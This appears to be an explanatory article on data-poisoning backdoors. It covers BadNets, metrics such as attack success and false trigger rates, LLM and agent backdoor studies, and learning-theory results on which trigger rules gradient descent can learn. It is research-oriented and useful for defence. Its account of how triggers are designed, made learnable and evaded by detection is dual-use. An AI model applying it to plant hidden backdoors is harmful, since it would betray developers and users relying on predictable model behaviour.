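# Learnability limits of data-poisoning backdoors in gradient-trained models

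## What a poisoned-data backdoor is

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input has a property that an attacker has chosen. On other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. In a poisoned-data backdoor, the attacker adds or alters some of the training examples instead of editing the model directly, and the model learns the behaviour through ordinary training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, in contrast to malicious code that a computer runs.

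### How a model learns from examples

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as an image or a passage of text, and returns an output, such as a category or the next word. To train it, a developer collects examples that each pair an input with a label, which is the output the model should give. The label for a photograph may be "stop sign". For a language model, the label is the word that actually comes next in the text, or a good answer to a question.

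A loss function turns each mistake into a number, close to zero when the output agrees with the label and larger the further off it is. If F_w(x) is the output of a network with weights w on the input x, training looks for weights that make the total loss small:

L(w) = Σ loss(F_w(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over all training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ).

Nobody knows how to find the best weights for a large network directly, so developers use gradient descent. For each weight, the computer calculates how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. The computer then moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, w ← w − η∇L(w), where η sets the step size, and repeats the process. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of the examples.

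This procedure does not distinguish correct labels from false ones. Every example adds a term to the sum, and all the terms affect the same weights. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) write the loss as L(clean data) + β·L(poisoned data), plus a penalty on complicated solutions. At β = 0 the model ignores the poison, and at β = 1 a poisoned example weighs as much as a clean one. In their two-dimensional toy problem, a heavily penalized classifier fitted the poisoned points only when β reached 1, while a more flexible classifier fitted them at low β.

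### BadNets and the basic terms

The attack goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They began with MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, switched on one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a false label, and added them to the training set. They repeated this for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one. On clean images, the networks' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the altered copies. On images with the pixel switched on, the networks returned the attacker's digit at least 99.91% of the time.

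They then poisoned a detector of US traffic signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector read between 90% and 94% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs, depending on which sticker was used. They also stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector read it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

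The trigger is the pattern that sets off the hidden behaviour, here the pixel or the sticker. The trigger rule is the yes/no function V that decides whether an input counts as triggered. For the pixel, V(x) = 1 if it is bright and V(x) = 0 if it is dark. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, calls this function the verifier. With a single pixel, the trigger and the rule are almost the same thing. They differ more when the rule depends on sentence structure, writing style or the statistics of many words, because one rule then covers an unlimited number of different inputs, and if a defender blocks a few of them, the rest still set off the backdoor. The payload is the behaviour the attacker wants on triggered inputs, such as a wrong digit, a fixed sentence, or a command that a software agent then runs.

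The poison count is the number of poisoned training examples, and the poison fraction is their share of the training set. Papers divide by different totals when they compute the fraction. Dai, Chen and Li (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, divide by the whole training set, while *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) divides by the clean examples alone. A hundred poisoned examples added to 900 clean ones make 10% by the first convention and 11.1% by the second. The choice between fraction and count matters more for language models, where experimenters have installed backdoors with about 250 documents in training sets of very different sizes.

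### Three measures, and why one is not enough

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears. The false trigger rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which it appears. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on its ordinary task when no trigger is present. Measuring all three requires inputs the model was not trained on, because a model can memorise its training examples without learning any rule behind them.

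A model that gives the payload in reply to every input has a 100% attack success rate, but its false trigger rate is also 100% because it has no trigger rule. Kaneko therefore scores a backdoor by balanced accuracy, (attack success rate + 1 − false trigger rate) / 2, which is 0.5 for this model, the same as for a coin toss.

Less extreme cases occur in practice. Kaneko fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on 10,000 triggered examples of a rule based on a secret weighted sum of 16 numbers. An input counts as triggered if the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024 falls in the upper half of its range. The payload appeared on 30% of fresh inputs, whether or not they were triggered. Balanced accuracy was 0.82 on the training examples but 0.50 on fresh inputs, so the model had memorised many examples without learning anything that generalised. With a simpler rule about one secret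 position in the sequence, the same model reached an attack success rate of 83% and a false trigger rate of 5%.

Clean accuracy does not measure the false trigger rate, because ordinary test inputs seldom come near the trigger. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) designed a backdoor meant to activate only when one trigger word appears in the instruction and another in the text the instruction applies to. A model trained only on examples with both words may respond to either alone, and a test set in which neither word is common would hardly reveal this. They therefore added negative examples, which contain an incomplete or misplaced set of the words and keep the correct answer. On one dataset they report an attack success rate of 100% and a false trigger rate below 2.06%, at a poison fraction of 3%. The 3% counts only the examples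 that carry the payload. Their default setup also has seven kinds of negative example, each as numerous as the payload examples, which would add another 21%.

Longer triggers misfire less often. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a study of agents that use software tools, one-word triggers misfired on 0.8% to 1.2% of 5,000 ordinary queries, depending on the model. Four-word triggers misfired on 0.1%, which would still mean a thousand unintended payloads in a million queries. The attack success rate on 1,000 triggered queries exceeded 94% in every configuration, and performance on a conversation benchmark fell by less than 1%.

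A high attack success rate can also have little to do with the poison. A clean classifier may mislabel a sentence because the attacker has rewritten it in an odd style. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* that the trigger mechanism was not the main source of the success reported for style and syntax triggers. They propose subtracting the success rate of the same inputs on a clean model from the attack success rate.

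### Ways into a model

Poisoning the training data is one of several ways to plant a backdoor, and the limits on what gradient descent can learn apply only when the attacker depends on gradient descent. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) separates attackers who corrupt only the data from those who also interfere with training and those who modify the model directly. *BadNets* does not fit neatly into the data-only group, because Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker to control the whole training process. In some of the digit experiments, they had to change the step size or the batch size before training would converge.

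An attacker who can edit a model's stored weights can insert a backdoor without any training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that its researchers built a backdoor into an agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the researchers chose neurons that rarely activate, and Microsoft has not seen anyone use the method in a real attack. Detecting the backdoor reliably requires comparing the model's weights with the originals.

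Training also uses random numbers, for instance to set the initial weights. Whoever controls them can plant information in a model even if its data and code are clean, and Kaneko describes a 2022 construction of this kind. An attacker inside the training pipeline could also leave every example untouched and choose the order of the batches. Each step of gradient descent starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the order has some influence on the final weights. Cryptographic backdoors, which aim at triggers that only the holder of a secret can recognise or produce, rely on channels other than the labels of poisoned data.

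Poisoned data can enter at each stage of a language model's training. Developers first train the model on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, where anyone can publish. They then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Many also use preference data, in which people or other models mark the better of two answers, and an attacker can poison those comparisons too. Outside suppliers are a weak point at every stage. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* notes that developers often treat datasets and pretrained weights as black boxes. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

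### Learning a rule from random examples

To install a backdoor through data, an attacker must get the model to learn the trigger rule. Learning theory has a standard definition of learning a rule, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A learner receives m inputs drawn at random from some distribution, each with its correct yes/no label, and must return a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of fresh inputs from the same distribution. The learner is allowed to fail with a small probability δ because the sample may be unrepresentative. Learning is efficient if the number of examples and the computing time grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

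Suppose each input has d = 1,000 yes/no features, such as whether a prompt contains each word on a list of 1,000. The trigger rule depends on k = 3 of these features, and only the attacker knows which three. The rule is a sparse function, meaning that it depends on only a few of its many input features. It could be a conjunction, which counts an input as triggered if all three features are present, or a parity, which counts an input as triggered if an odd number of the three are present. If each feature is present with probability one half, independently of the others, the two rules behave as follows.

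| Chosen features present | Share of inputs | Conjunction | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | not triggered | not triggered |
| 1 | 3/8 | not triggered | triggered |
| 2 | 3/8 | not triggered | not triggered |
| 3 | 1/8 | triggered | triggered |

There are 166,167,000 ways to choose three features out of 1,000, so for either version there are N = 166,167,000 candidate rules. A candidate with error above ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any bad candidate survives is therefore below N·e^(−εm). To keep that chance under δ it is enough to have

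m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For ε = 5% and δ = 1%, this gives 471 examples for both the parity and the conjunction. A computer could check every candidate rule against them and keep one that fits. Gradient descent does not check candidates one by one, and its ability to find the rule from the same examples differs sharply between the two versions.

The overall error ε can also be low when a backdoor has failed. Under the conjunction, only one input in eight is triggered, so a model that never gives the payload is wrong on just 12.5% of inputs, with an attack success rate of zero. At an error of 5%, the model could still miss 40% of the triggered inputs. Separate error rates for triggered and untriggered inputs show whether the backdoor works.

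### Four separate questions

Whether gradient descent can learn a trigger rule is a separate question from how much poisoned data it needs to do so. In Kaneko's experiment with the secret weighted sum, balanced accuracy stayed at chance as the number of triggered examples rose from 10 to 10,000. For the rule about one position, it rose steadily over the same range, so it makes sense to ask how much poisoned data that rule requires.

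A backdoor is persistent if it survives later training on clean data. Gu and colleagues took their poisoned detector of US signs, retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs, and measured 74.9% accuracy on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. A network retrained from unpoisoned weights scored 72.7% and 70.2%, respectively. Part of the backdoor had survived, though the attack was much weaker than on the original signs.

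A defender may want to detect that a model has a backdoor, find one input that triggers it, recover the whole trigger rule, or only remove the behaviour. Achieving one of these goals does not guarantee the others. Retraining may remove a backdoor whose rule nobody has identified, and a defender who knows one working trigger may still be unable to predict others.

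## How gradient descent detects a trigger

Gradient descent updates a network using averages over examples. At the start of training, these averages are close to the correlations between single input features and the label. Gradient descent quickly finds a trigger rule that shows up in these correlations, but the network can train for a long time before making any progress on a rule that doesn't.

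### The first gradient step

Take a network with one layer of neurons between the input and the output:

F(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ·σ(wⱼ·x)

Neuron j multiplies each input feature xᵢ by a weight wⱼᵢ and adds up the results. The ReLU function σ leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The output weight aⱼ sets how much the neuron contributes to the network's output, F(x). Each example's label is the value of the trigger rule, V(x), and its loss is ½(F(x) − V(x))².

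By the chain rule, the loss rises with the weight wⱼᵢ at the rate

(F(x) − V(x)) · aⱼ · gⱼ(x) · xᵢ

where the gate gⱼ(x) is 1 if the neuron is active on this input and 0 if it is not. Training usually starts from small random weights, so F(x) is close to zero and the first factor is close to −V(x). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the first step changes the weight by about

η · aⱼ · (average of V(x)·gⱼ(x)·xᵢ over the examples).

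Without the gate, this would be an average of label times input. A neuron with random weights is active on about half of all inputs, and with hundreds of input features, its gate depends very little on any one of them. The gated average is therefore roughly half the average of V(x)·xᵢ. If xᵢ is +1 as often as −1, the average of V(x)·xᵢ is the covariance of the feature and the label, which is their correlation before rescaling. It is positive if the feature tends to be present with the payload, negative if the feature tends to be absent when the payload is present, and zero if they are uncorrelated. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman et al., 2022) derives the same kind of expression for a single ReLU neuron. Other loss functions change the constants in the expression.

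The output weights follow a similar formula, with the neuron's activation in place of xᵢ. So if a pretrained network already has a neuron that responds to some combination of features, that combination acts as a single feature in further training.

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analysed the first step of gradient descent for a whole layer. They assumed normally distributed inputs and let the numbers of examples, input features and neurons grow at the same rate. Under these assumptions, the first step moves the weights of all neurons along almost the same direction. This direction aligns with the linear part of the target, the part that a weighted sum of the input features can express. A model fitted on the updated neurons could not beat the best linear model after a small step, but for certain targets it could after a much larger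 one.

### The signal from a conjunction and from a parity

In the example with 1,000 features and a trigger rule that depends on three of them, code each feature as +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent. Call the three chosen features x₁, x₂ and x₃. The factor (1 + xᵢ)/2 is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, so the conjunction is a product of three such factors:

V = (1 + x₁)/2 · (1 + x₂)/2 · (1 + x₃)/2
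= ⅛ (1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃)

Every subset of the three features appears once, with the coefficient ⅛. For k features there are 2^k subsets, each with the coefficient 2^(−k). *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) uses the general form of this expansion, in which any function of ±1 features is a weighted sum of products of those features.

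The signal on x₁ is the average of V·x₁ over all inputs. Since the features are independent and average to zero, every product of different features averages to zero. The only term left is ⅛·x₁², which is always ⅛, so the signal on x₁ is ⅛. The same calculation gives ⅛ for x₂ and x₃, and zero for the other 997 features.

In a finite sample, the averages for those 997 features are not exactly zero. For the ⅛ to stand out from about 1,000 random values, the sample must contain about ln(1,000)/(⅛)² = 64 × 6.9 ≈ 440 examples, up to a constant factor. At that size, a typical irrelevant average is about 0.017 from zero and the largest is about 0.06 from zero, which is half of ⅛. A search through all the candidate rules needs a similar number of examples, since 471 suffice.

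Once the network has found the three features, it can detect the trigger with a simple threshold on their sum. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ equals 3 if all three are present and is at most 1 otherwise, so a threshold at 2 separates the triggered inputs from the rest. Early in training, however, each feature raises the output separately, so the network may produce the payload when only one or two of them are present. Huang and colleagues suppressed this kind of misfire with negative examples.

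For the parity of three features, the expansion is much shorter:

V = ½ + ½·x₁x₂x₃

If you multiply the parity of the three features by any one feature, or by the product of any two, the average is zero. Half of the inputs that contain feature 1 are triggered, and so are half of those that lack it. Even if you know two of the three features, the chance that the input is triggered is still one half. Barak and colleagues point out that a learner that guesses a set of features gets no feedback from correlations unless the guess is exactly right. More examples make the measured averages more precise, but the averages for wrong guesses still approach zero.

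The gate of a ReLU neuron adds a very small signal. Multiplying a parity's label by one of its k features cancels that feature and leaves a product of k − 1 features, while multiplying by an irrelevant feature gives a product of k + 1. The gate correlates slightly more with the shorter product. Barak and colleagues calculate that, for a neuron whose weights are all equal, the difference is on the order of n^(−(k−1)/2), where n is the number of input features, so about n^(k−1) examples are enough to find the parity's features. Their theorem for full networks covers even k. A parity of four features among 1,000 would take roughly a billion examples by this calculation, compared with about 1,800 for a conjunction of four by the estimate used above. Lower bounds for noisy gradient methods show that the difficulty is not specific to this kind of neuron.

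These calculations assume that every combination of features is equally common, but an attacker who chooses the poisoned inputs can change that. If the features have an average value μ instead of zero, the first gradient is proportional to μ^(k−1) on the parity's own features and to μ^(k+1) on the others, according to *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023).

### Rare triggers and uninformative parts

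A trigger can be "weakly correlated" with its payload in two different ways. It may be so rare that it has little effect on the overall statistics, or its parts may individually carry no information about the payload.

Suppose a trigger appears in 0.1% of examples and is always followed by the target output, which also occurs in 10% of the other examples. The correlation between the trigger and the output across the dataset is only about 0.09, because nearly all occurrences of the output are in examples without the trigger.

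The evidence is strong despite this small correlation. In 100,000 examples, the trigger appears 100 times, always with the target output. By chance, about 10 of those 100 examples would have that output, with a standard deviation of 3, so the observed count is 30 standard deviations too high. If the same 100 examples were among ten million, the correlation would fall to about 0.009, but the observed and expected counts would still be 100 and 10. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) uses z-scores like this one, computed for words and sentence structures, to filter suspicious training data. For each single feature of a uniform parity, the expected z-score is zero.

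The gradient formula also shows why rare triggers can be learned. Suppose the trigger is one bright pixel in a position that is dark in all other examples, coded as 0. An example without the trigger multiplies the gradient for that pixel's weight by zero, so it does not move the weight. Only the triggered examples move it, all in the direction that favours the target output. The gradient is averaged over all examples, so the weight moves slowly at first. As the network learns the clean examples, their errors F(x) − V(x) shrink, and the poisoned examples account for a growing share of the remaining gradient.

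Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested how rare a pattern can be and still be learned. They added a fixed pattern to a few images of one class, without changing the labels, in three datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 training images. They then counted the test images for which adding the pattern raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1. With a pattern of strong random pixel values, this count rose markedly after only one to three training images were altered, in all six combinations of dataset and class tested. Small, localized patterns generally had less effect than patterns spread over many pixels. A rise of 0.1 in probability is far less than a working backdoor needs, but it shows that the networks had learned the association. Penalizing large weights and adding random noise to the inputs both weakened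 the effect, but limiting the size of the gradients did not.

Gradient descent therefore learns a rare trigger more slowly, and the trigger's signal is more vulnerable to such penalties, but the signal is present from the first step. When the parts of a trigger are uninformative on their own, gradient descent may have almost no first-order signal to learn from, even if half of the training examples contain the trigger.

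### Clean examples that contain the trigger

So far, every example with the trigger has also had the target output. If the trigger is an ordinary word or phrase, some clean examples will contain it too, usually with a different output. Let π be the poison fraction, b the share of clean examples that contain the trigger by chance, and q the share of those that have the target output anyway. Then

P(target | trigger) = (π + (1 − π)·b·q) / (π + (1 − π)·b).

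For a poison fraction of 0.1% and q = 10%, this gives:

| Clean examples that contain the trigger | P(target given trigger) |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| 0.01% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 55% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 11% |

For small poison fractions, the result depends almost entirely on the ratio of b to π. With ten times as much poison, the attacker can use a trigger that is ten times as common and get nearly the same probability of the payload. If a classifier chooses the more likely of two outputs using only the trigger, it outputs the payload as long as there are fewer than about 1.25 clean triggered examples for each poisoned one. A language model that samples its output could still produce the payload 18% of the time when clean triggered examples outnumber poisoned ones ten to one.

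A real model can also use the rest of the input to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. If the poisoned examples share another property, such as a topic or the trigger's position, the model can learn a rule that requires both the trigger and that property. The backdoor may then fail on inputs that contain the trigger but lack the property.

### What sets the speed of learning

In work first posted in 2021, Cinà and colleagues gave early evidence on how fast classifiers learn backdoors. Their backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test inputs as the weight β of the poisoned examples rises from 0 to 1. Each point on the curve is the loss of a fully trained classifier, so "fast" learning here means that the classifier adopts the backdoor at a low β, not that it needs few training steps.

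Experiments on simple classifiers used poison fractions of 1%, 10% and 20%, doubled the side length of square triggers or made a faint pattern more visible, and changed the penalty on complicated solutions. The curves fell faster with more poison, a larger or more visible trigger, and a weaker penalty. Some settings gave high accuracy on clean images but a weak backdoor, because the classifier was flexible enough to learn the ordinary task but not to learn the trigger too. Fewer settings gave this result when the trigger was stronger.

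They also trained two image-recognition networks, ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50, on photographs in ten classes. An epoch is one pass through the training set. The attack success rates were:

| Network | Epochs | 5% poison | 15% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 10 | 41.6% | 88.0% |
| ResNet18 | 50 | 52.6% | 88.9% |
| ResNet50 | 10 | 72.0% | 94.4% |
| ResNet50 | 50 | 80.7% | 95.1% |

Clean accuracy was between 95.7% and 98.9% in all eight cases. Cinà and colleagues summarise each curve by its slope at β = 0, rescaled so that 1 means the fastest learning. This number is much less informative for the networks than for simple classifiers. For ResNet18 after ten epochs, their estimate closest to β = 0 was 0.9955 at both poison fractions, although the attack success rate was more than twice as high at the 15% fraction.

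*A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) derives how many training steps gradient descent takes to detect a trigger. In the paper's model, an image consists of patches, one of which contains one of K equally common ordinary features. The attacker replaces a background patch with a fixed trigger and changes the label. The network has two layers, and its neurons respond to a weak signal in proportion to the signal's cube.

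Let s be a neuron's response to the trigger before cubing. Each poisoned example pushes s up by an amount proportional to s² and to the squared strength of the trigger, ‖v‖². Averaged over the training set, s grows at a rate proportional to π·‖v‖²·s², so the time it takes to become large is proportional to 1/(π·‖v‖²·s₀), where s₀ is the response at the start. Since s₀ is itself proportional to ‖v‖, the time to learn the trigger is proportional to 1/(π·‖v‖³). An ordinary feature of strength ‖u‖ appears in a share 1/K of the examples and takes a time proportional to K/‖u‖³. The ratio of the two times is

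(time for an ordinary feature) / (time for the trigger) ≈ K · π · (‖v‖/‖u‖)³.

With 20 ordinary features, 1% poison and a trigger as strong as a feature, the ratio of the trigger's learning speed to a feature's is 0.2, so the network takes five times as long to learn the trigger. If the trigger is twice as strong, the ratio is 1.6 and the network learns the trigger first. The poisoned images also hinder learning of the ordinary features, because they pair features of the original class with the new label, but this has little effect when they are few. The derivation assumes that the trigger does not overlap with any ordinary feature. It also treats the trigger as one fixed patch, so it does not cover rules such as parities, whose parts are uninformative on their own.

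Li and Liu poisoned 5% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and found that the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first five epochs. With 10,000 training images of handwritten digits, the attack success rate settled above 95% after 18 epochs at 2% poison and after 9 epochs at 10%. At 2% poison, the final attack success rate was 99% with 10,000 images but 1% with 4,000. The larger set contained 200 poisoned images instead of 80, but it probably also gave the network more gradient steps per epoch, since Li and Liu kept the other training settings unchanged. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the poison count.

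The effect of trigger strength depends on the model. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, show that a linear classifier detects the trigger only through the shift it causes in the average of the poisoned examples. Training tilts the classifier towards the trigger by an amount proportional to the poison fraction times the trigger strength. A network whose features can adapt to the data also learns a detector that responds to the square of the trigger signal, so a weaker trigger is enough.

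A stronger trigger does not always help the attacker. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses linear models with a penalty on large weights and finds that the alignment between the learned weights and the trigger peaks at a finite trigger strength and then declines. The same effect appeared in experiments with a ResNet18.

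## Which sparse rules gradient descent learns slowly or not at all

A parity of three features gives a ReLU neuron almost no first-order signal. Another kind of network might do better, and nobody can test every design, but Kearns (1998) devised a model of learning, based on statistical queries, in which one proof can cover them all.

### Learning from noisy averages

A statistical-query learner gets information about the data only through averages, not from individual examples. For each query, it submits a function g(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of g over the distribution of examples, to within a tolerance τ. In practice, a learner estimates this average from a sample. An average over m examples is typically off by about 1/√m, so a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to roughly 10,000 examples.

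In a correlational statistical query, the function has the form g(x)·y, so the answer is the correlation between the label and some function of the input. Gradient descent on the squared loss needs no other kind, as *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) points out. For a network F with a weight w, the gradient of ½(F(x) − y)² is

F(x)·∂F/∂w − y·∂F/∂w.

The first term does not contain the label, so a learner that knows the input distribution can compute its average without any labels. The average of the second term is a correlational query. Each weight requires one query per training step.

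A general statistical query can also transform the label, for instance by squaring it. For a yes/no trigger rule this gains nothing. Code the label as y = +1 on triggered inputs and y = −1 on the rest. Every query then splits into

g(x, y) = ½[g(x, 1) + g(x, −1)] + y·½[g(x, 1) − g(x, −1)],

where the first part contains no label and the second is correlational. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020) credits this reduction to Bshouty and Feldman. A limit on correlational queries is therefore a limit on all statistical queries about such a rule, whatever the loss function.

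### The lower bound for parities

The 1,000 features form N = 166,167,000 possible triples. With the ±1 coding, the parity of a triple S is the product of its three features, χ_S(x). Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero.

Suppose the learner asks for the correlation between the label and a function h(x) with values between −1 and 1. If the hidden triple is S, the true answer is c_S, the average of h·χ_S. Because the N products are uncorrelated with one another, Bessel's inequality applies:

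Σ c_S² ≤ average of h² ≤ 1.

At most 1/τ² of the triples can therefore have a c_S larger than τ in size. For all the others, zero is an acceptable answer. If the learner keeps receiving zeros, each query excludes at most 1/τ² candidates, and to exclude all but one the number of queries q must satisfy

q/τ² ≥ N − 1.

At a tolerance of 0.01, each query excludes at most 10,000 triples, so the learner needs at least 16,617 queries. Blum and colleagues proved the general result in 1994. *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (2024) gives a form of it for parities over any subset of m features, where a learner at tolerance τ needs at least on the order of 2^m·τ² queries. *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2017) uses the same process of elimination to bound the number of queries for functions with real-valued outputs.

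Training a network with 100,000 weights uses more than 16,617 queries in a single step, so the bound does not by itself require many steps or a million examples. It restricts the product of the number of queries and their precision, which is closer to a limit on total computation. With d = 1,000 features, training that uses one fresh example per step and updates 1,000 input weights per neuron would reach a total of d^k after about d^(k−1) steps, which is a million steps for the parity of three features.

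Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, apply the argument to gradients directly. They fix the weights of a network, draw the target function at random from a family H of uncorrelated functions, and ask how much the gradient varies with the draw. For the squared loss, the only part that depends on the target h is the average of h(x)·∂F/∂w. By Bessel's inequality again, the squares of these averages add up to at most the average of (∂F/∂w)², so the mean over the family is smaller by a factor of |H|. Their theorem is

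variance of the gradient ≤ G²/|H|,

where G² bounds the average squared gradient of the network's output. For the 166 million triples, the gradient typically differs from one hidden rule to another by at most G/12,900. The bound holds for every architecture, and extra layers or neurons do not remove it.

In their experiment, the parity depended on a random subset of the d features, each included with probability one half. The network had one hidden layer of 10·d ReLU neurons, enough to represent every such parity. Its accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 it did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time. The same kind of bound covers periodic functions of a weighted sum when the inputs follow a smooth distribution. These functions resemble Kaneko's rule about the remainder of a secret sum.

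### Enough data, too much computation

The 1,000-feature parity is hard to find even though a few dozen examples are enough to determine it. A yes/no label carries at most one bit, and 27 bits can distinguish only 134 million candidates, fewer than the 166 million possible triples, so the minimum is 28 examples. Random examples come close to this minimum. Each one rules out a given wrong parity with probability one half, so on average 0.62 wrong triples remain after 28 examples and fewer than 0.01 after 34. (The earlier figure of 471 allowed for wrong rules that err on only 5% of inputs, whereas a wrong parity errs on half.) Gradient methods need on the order of d^(k−1) examples, which is a million here.

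An algorithm that looks at individual examples can avoid both exhaustive search and this difficulty. If present and absent features are coded as 1 and 0, each example gives a linear equation, modulo 2, in 1,000 unknowns, each indicating whether a feature belongs to the rule. Somewhat more than 1,000 examples usually determine the solution, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, finds it quickly.

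This shortcut depends on correct labels. Barak and colleagues explain that if even a very small share of the labels is wrong, computer scientists believe learning a sparse parity takes d^Ω(k) steps, where the exponent grows at least in proportion to k. Cryptographers have built several schemes on that belief, and *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) still relies on it to prove a hardness result. A poisoned training set may well contain such noise, because the labels of the clean examples don't follow the trigger rule.

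Some methods learn a general function of k unknown features faster than exhaustive search, but they only reduce the exponent. *A Faster Algorithm Enumerating Relevant Features over Finite Fields* (2019) cites one that takes time of order d^(0.8k). Ignoring constant factors, that is about 16 million operations for three features among 1,000, compared with a billion for d³. So gradient descent is not unusually bad at learning noisy sparse parities.

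### Leap

Most rules are between a conjunction and a parity in how hard they are for gradient descent to learn. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) measures this difficulty by a rule's leap.

Write the rule as a weighted sum of products of ±1 features, and list the sets of features S₁, …, S_m whose products have a non-zero weight. Put these sets in some order. For each set, count the features that none of the earlier sets contain, and note the largest count. The leap is the smallest value that this largest count can take under any ordering:

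Leap = min over orderings of max over i of |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|.

The expansion of a conjunction of three features contains x₁, x₂ and x₃ as separate terms. A learner can learn them one at a time, and the remaining products add no new features, so the leap is 1. The expansion of the parity contains only x₁x₂x₃ besides the constant, so a learner must learn all three features at once and the leap is 3. The staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1 because each product adds one feature to the term before it.

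The staircase takes the values ±1 and ±3, so it is not yet a yes/no rule. Its sign is one, with the expansion

½(x₁ + x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ + x₁x₂x₃).

Under this rule, the label follows feature 1, except that it flips when feature 2 is absent and feature 3 is present. Features 2 and 3 are individually uncorrelated with the label, as in a parity. Gradient descent can still find them because feature 1 has a correlation of ½ with the label. Once a neuron has a large weight on feature 1, its gate depends on that feature, and the average of V·gate·x₂ includes a term in the product x₁x₂.

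Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the number of training steps is of order d^max(Leap−1, 1). For rules on three of 1,000 features this gives:

| Rule | Products in its expansion | Leap | Steps, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three present | all seven | 1 | 1,000 |
| Sign of the staircase | x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₃, x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 1,000 |
| At least one present and at least one absent | x₁x₂, x₁x₃, x₂x₃ | 2 | 1,000 |
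| An odd number present | x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 1,000,000 |

Leap describes how the amount of training needed grows with d when the number of relevant features is fixed, but it leaves out factors that depend on that number. A conjunction of 20 features also has leap 1, but each feature has a signal of only 2⁻²⁰. By the estimate used for the conjunction of three, detecting that signal would take more than seven trillion uniformly random examples. A large rule can also have an easy part that identifies its features and another part that is still hard to learn. Abbe and colleagues give the example of a weighted sum of many features plus a parity on some of them. An ordinary network can find the relevant features from the sum but may still have difficulty expressing the parity.

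### Conjecture and proof

The conjecture concerns fully connected networks trained on the squared loss by online stochastic gradient descent, which uses a fresh random example at each step. The initial weights are random and favour no direction, and the inputs are either uniform ±1 features or independent normally distributed ones. Abbe and colleagues expect about d^max(Leap−1, 1) steps to be both necessary and sufficient for all but an exceptional set of coefficients. Some exceptions are unavoidable, since their earlier work found special leap-1 functions that a two-layer network does not learn in a number of steps proportional to d.

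Their theorems are narrower and cover normally distributed inputs, for which the definition of leap counts a feature several times if it enters through a higher-degree polynomial. The network has two layers, and training adjusts the input weights, within bounds, before the output weights. For a single product of D features, this procedure learns the function after about d^(D−1) steps, up to logarithmic factors. If training of the first layer stops much earlier, a small network cannot fit the function at all, whatever its output weights. For sums of nested products, where each product contains the one before it, they show that the network finds the features in sequence.

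They also ran training without these modifications, using a network of 300 neurons and 100 uniform ±1 features. The target was the sum of four products, which multiplied the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 relevant features respectively. The test error fell in four drops separated by plateaus. The network learned the first feature in about d steps, each of the next two groups of four in about d³, and the final group of five in about d⁴.

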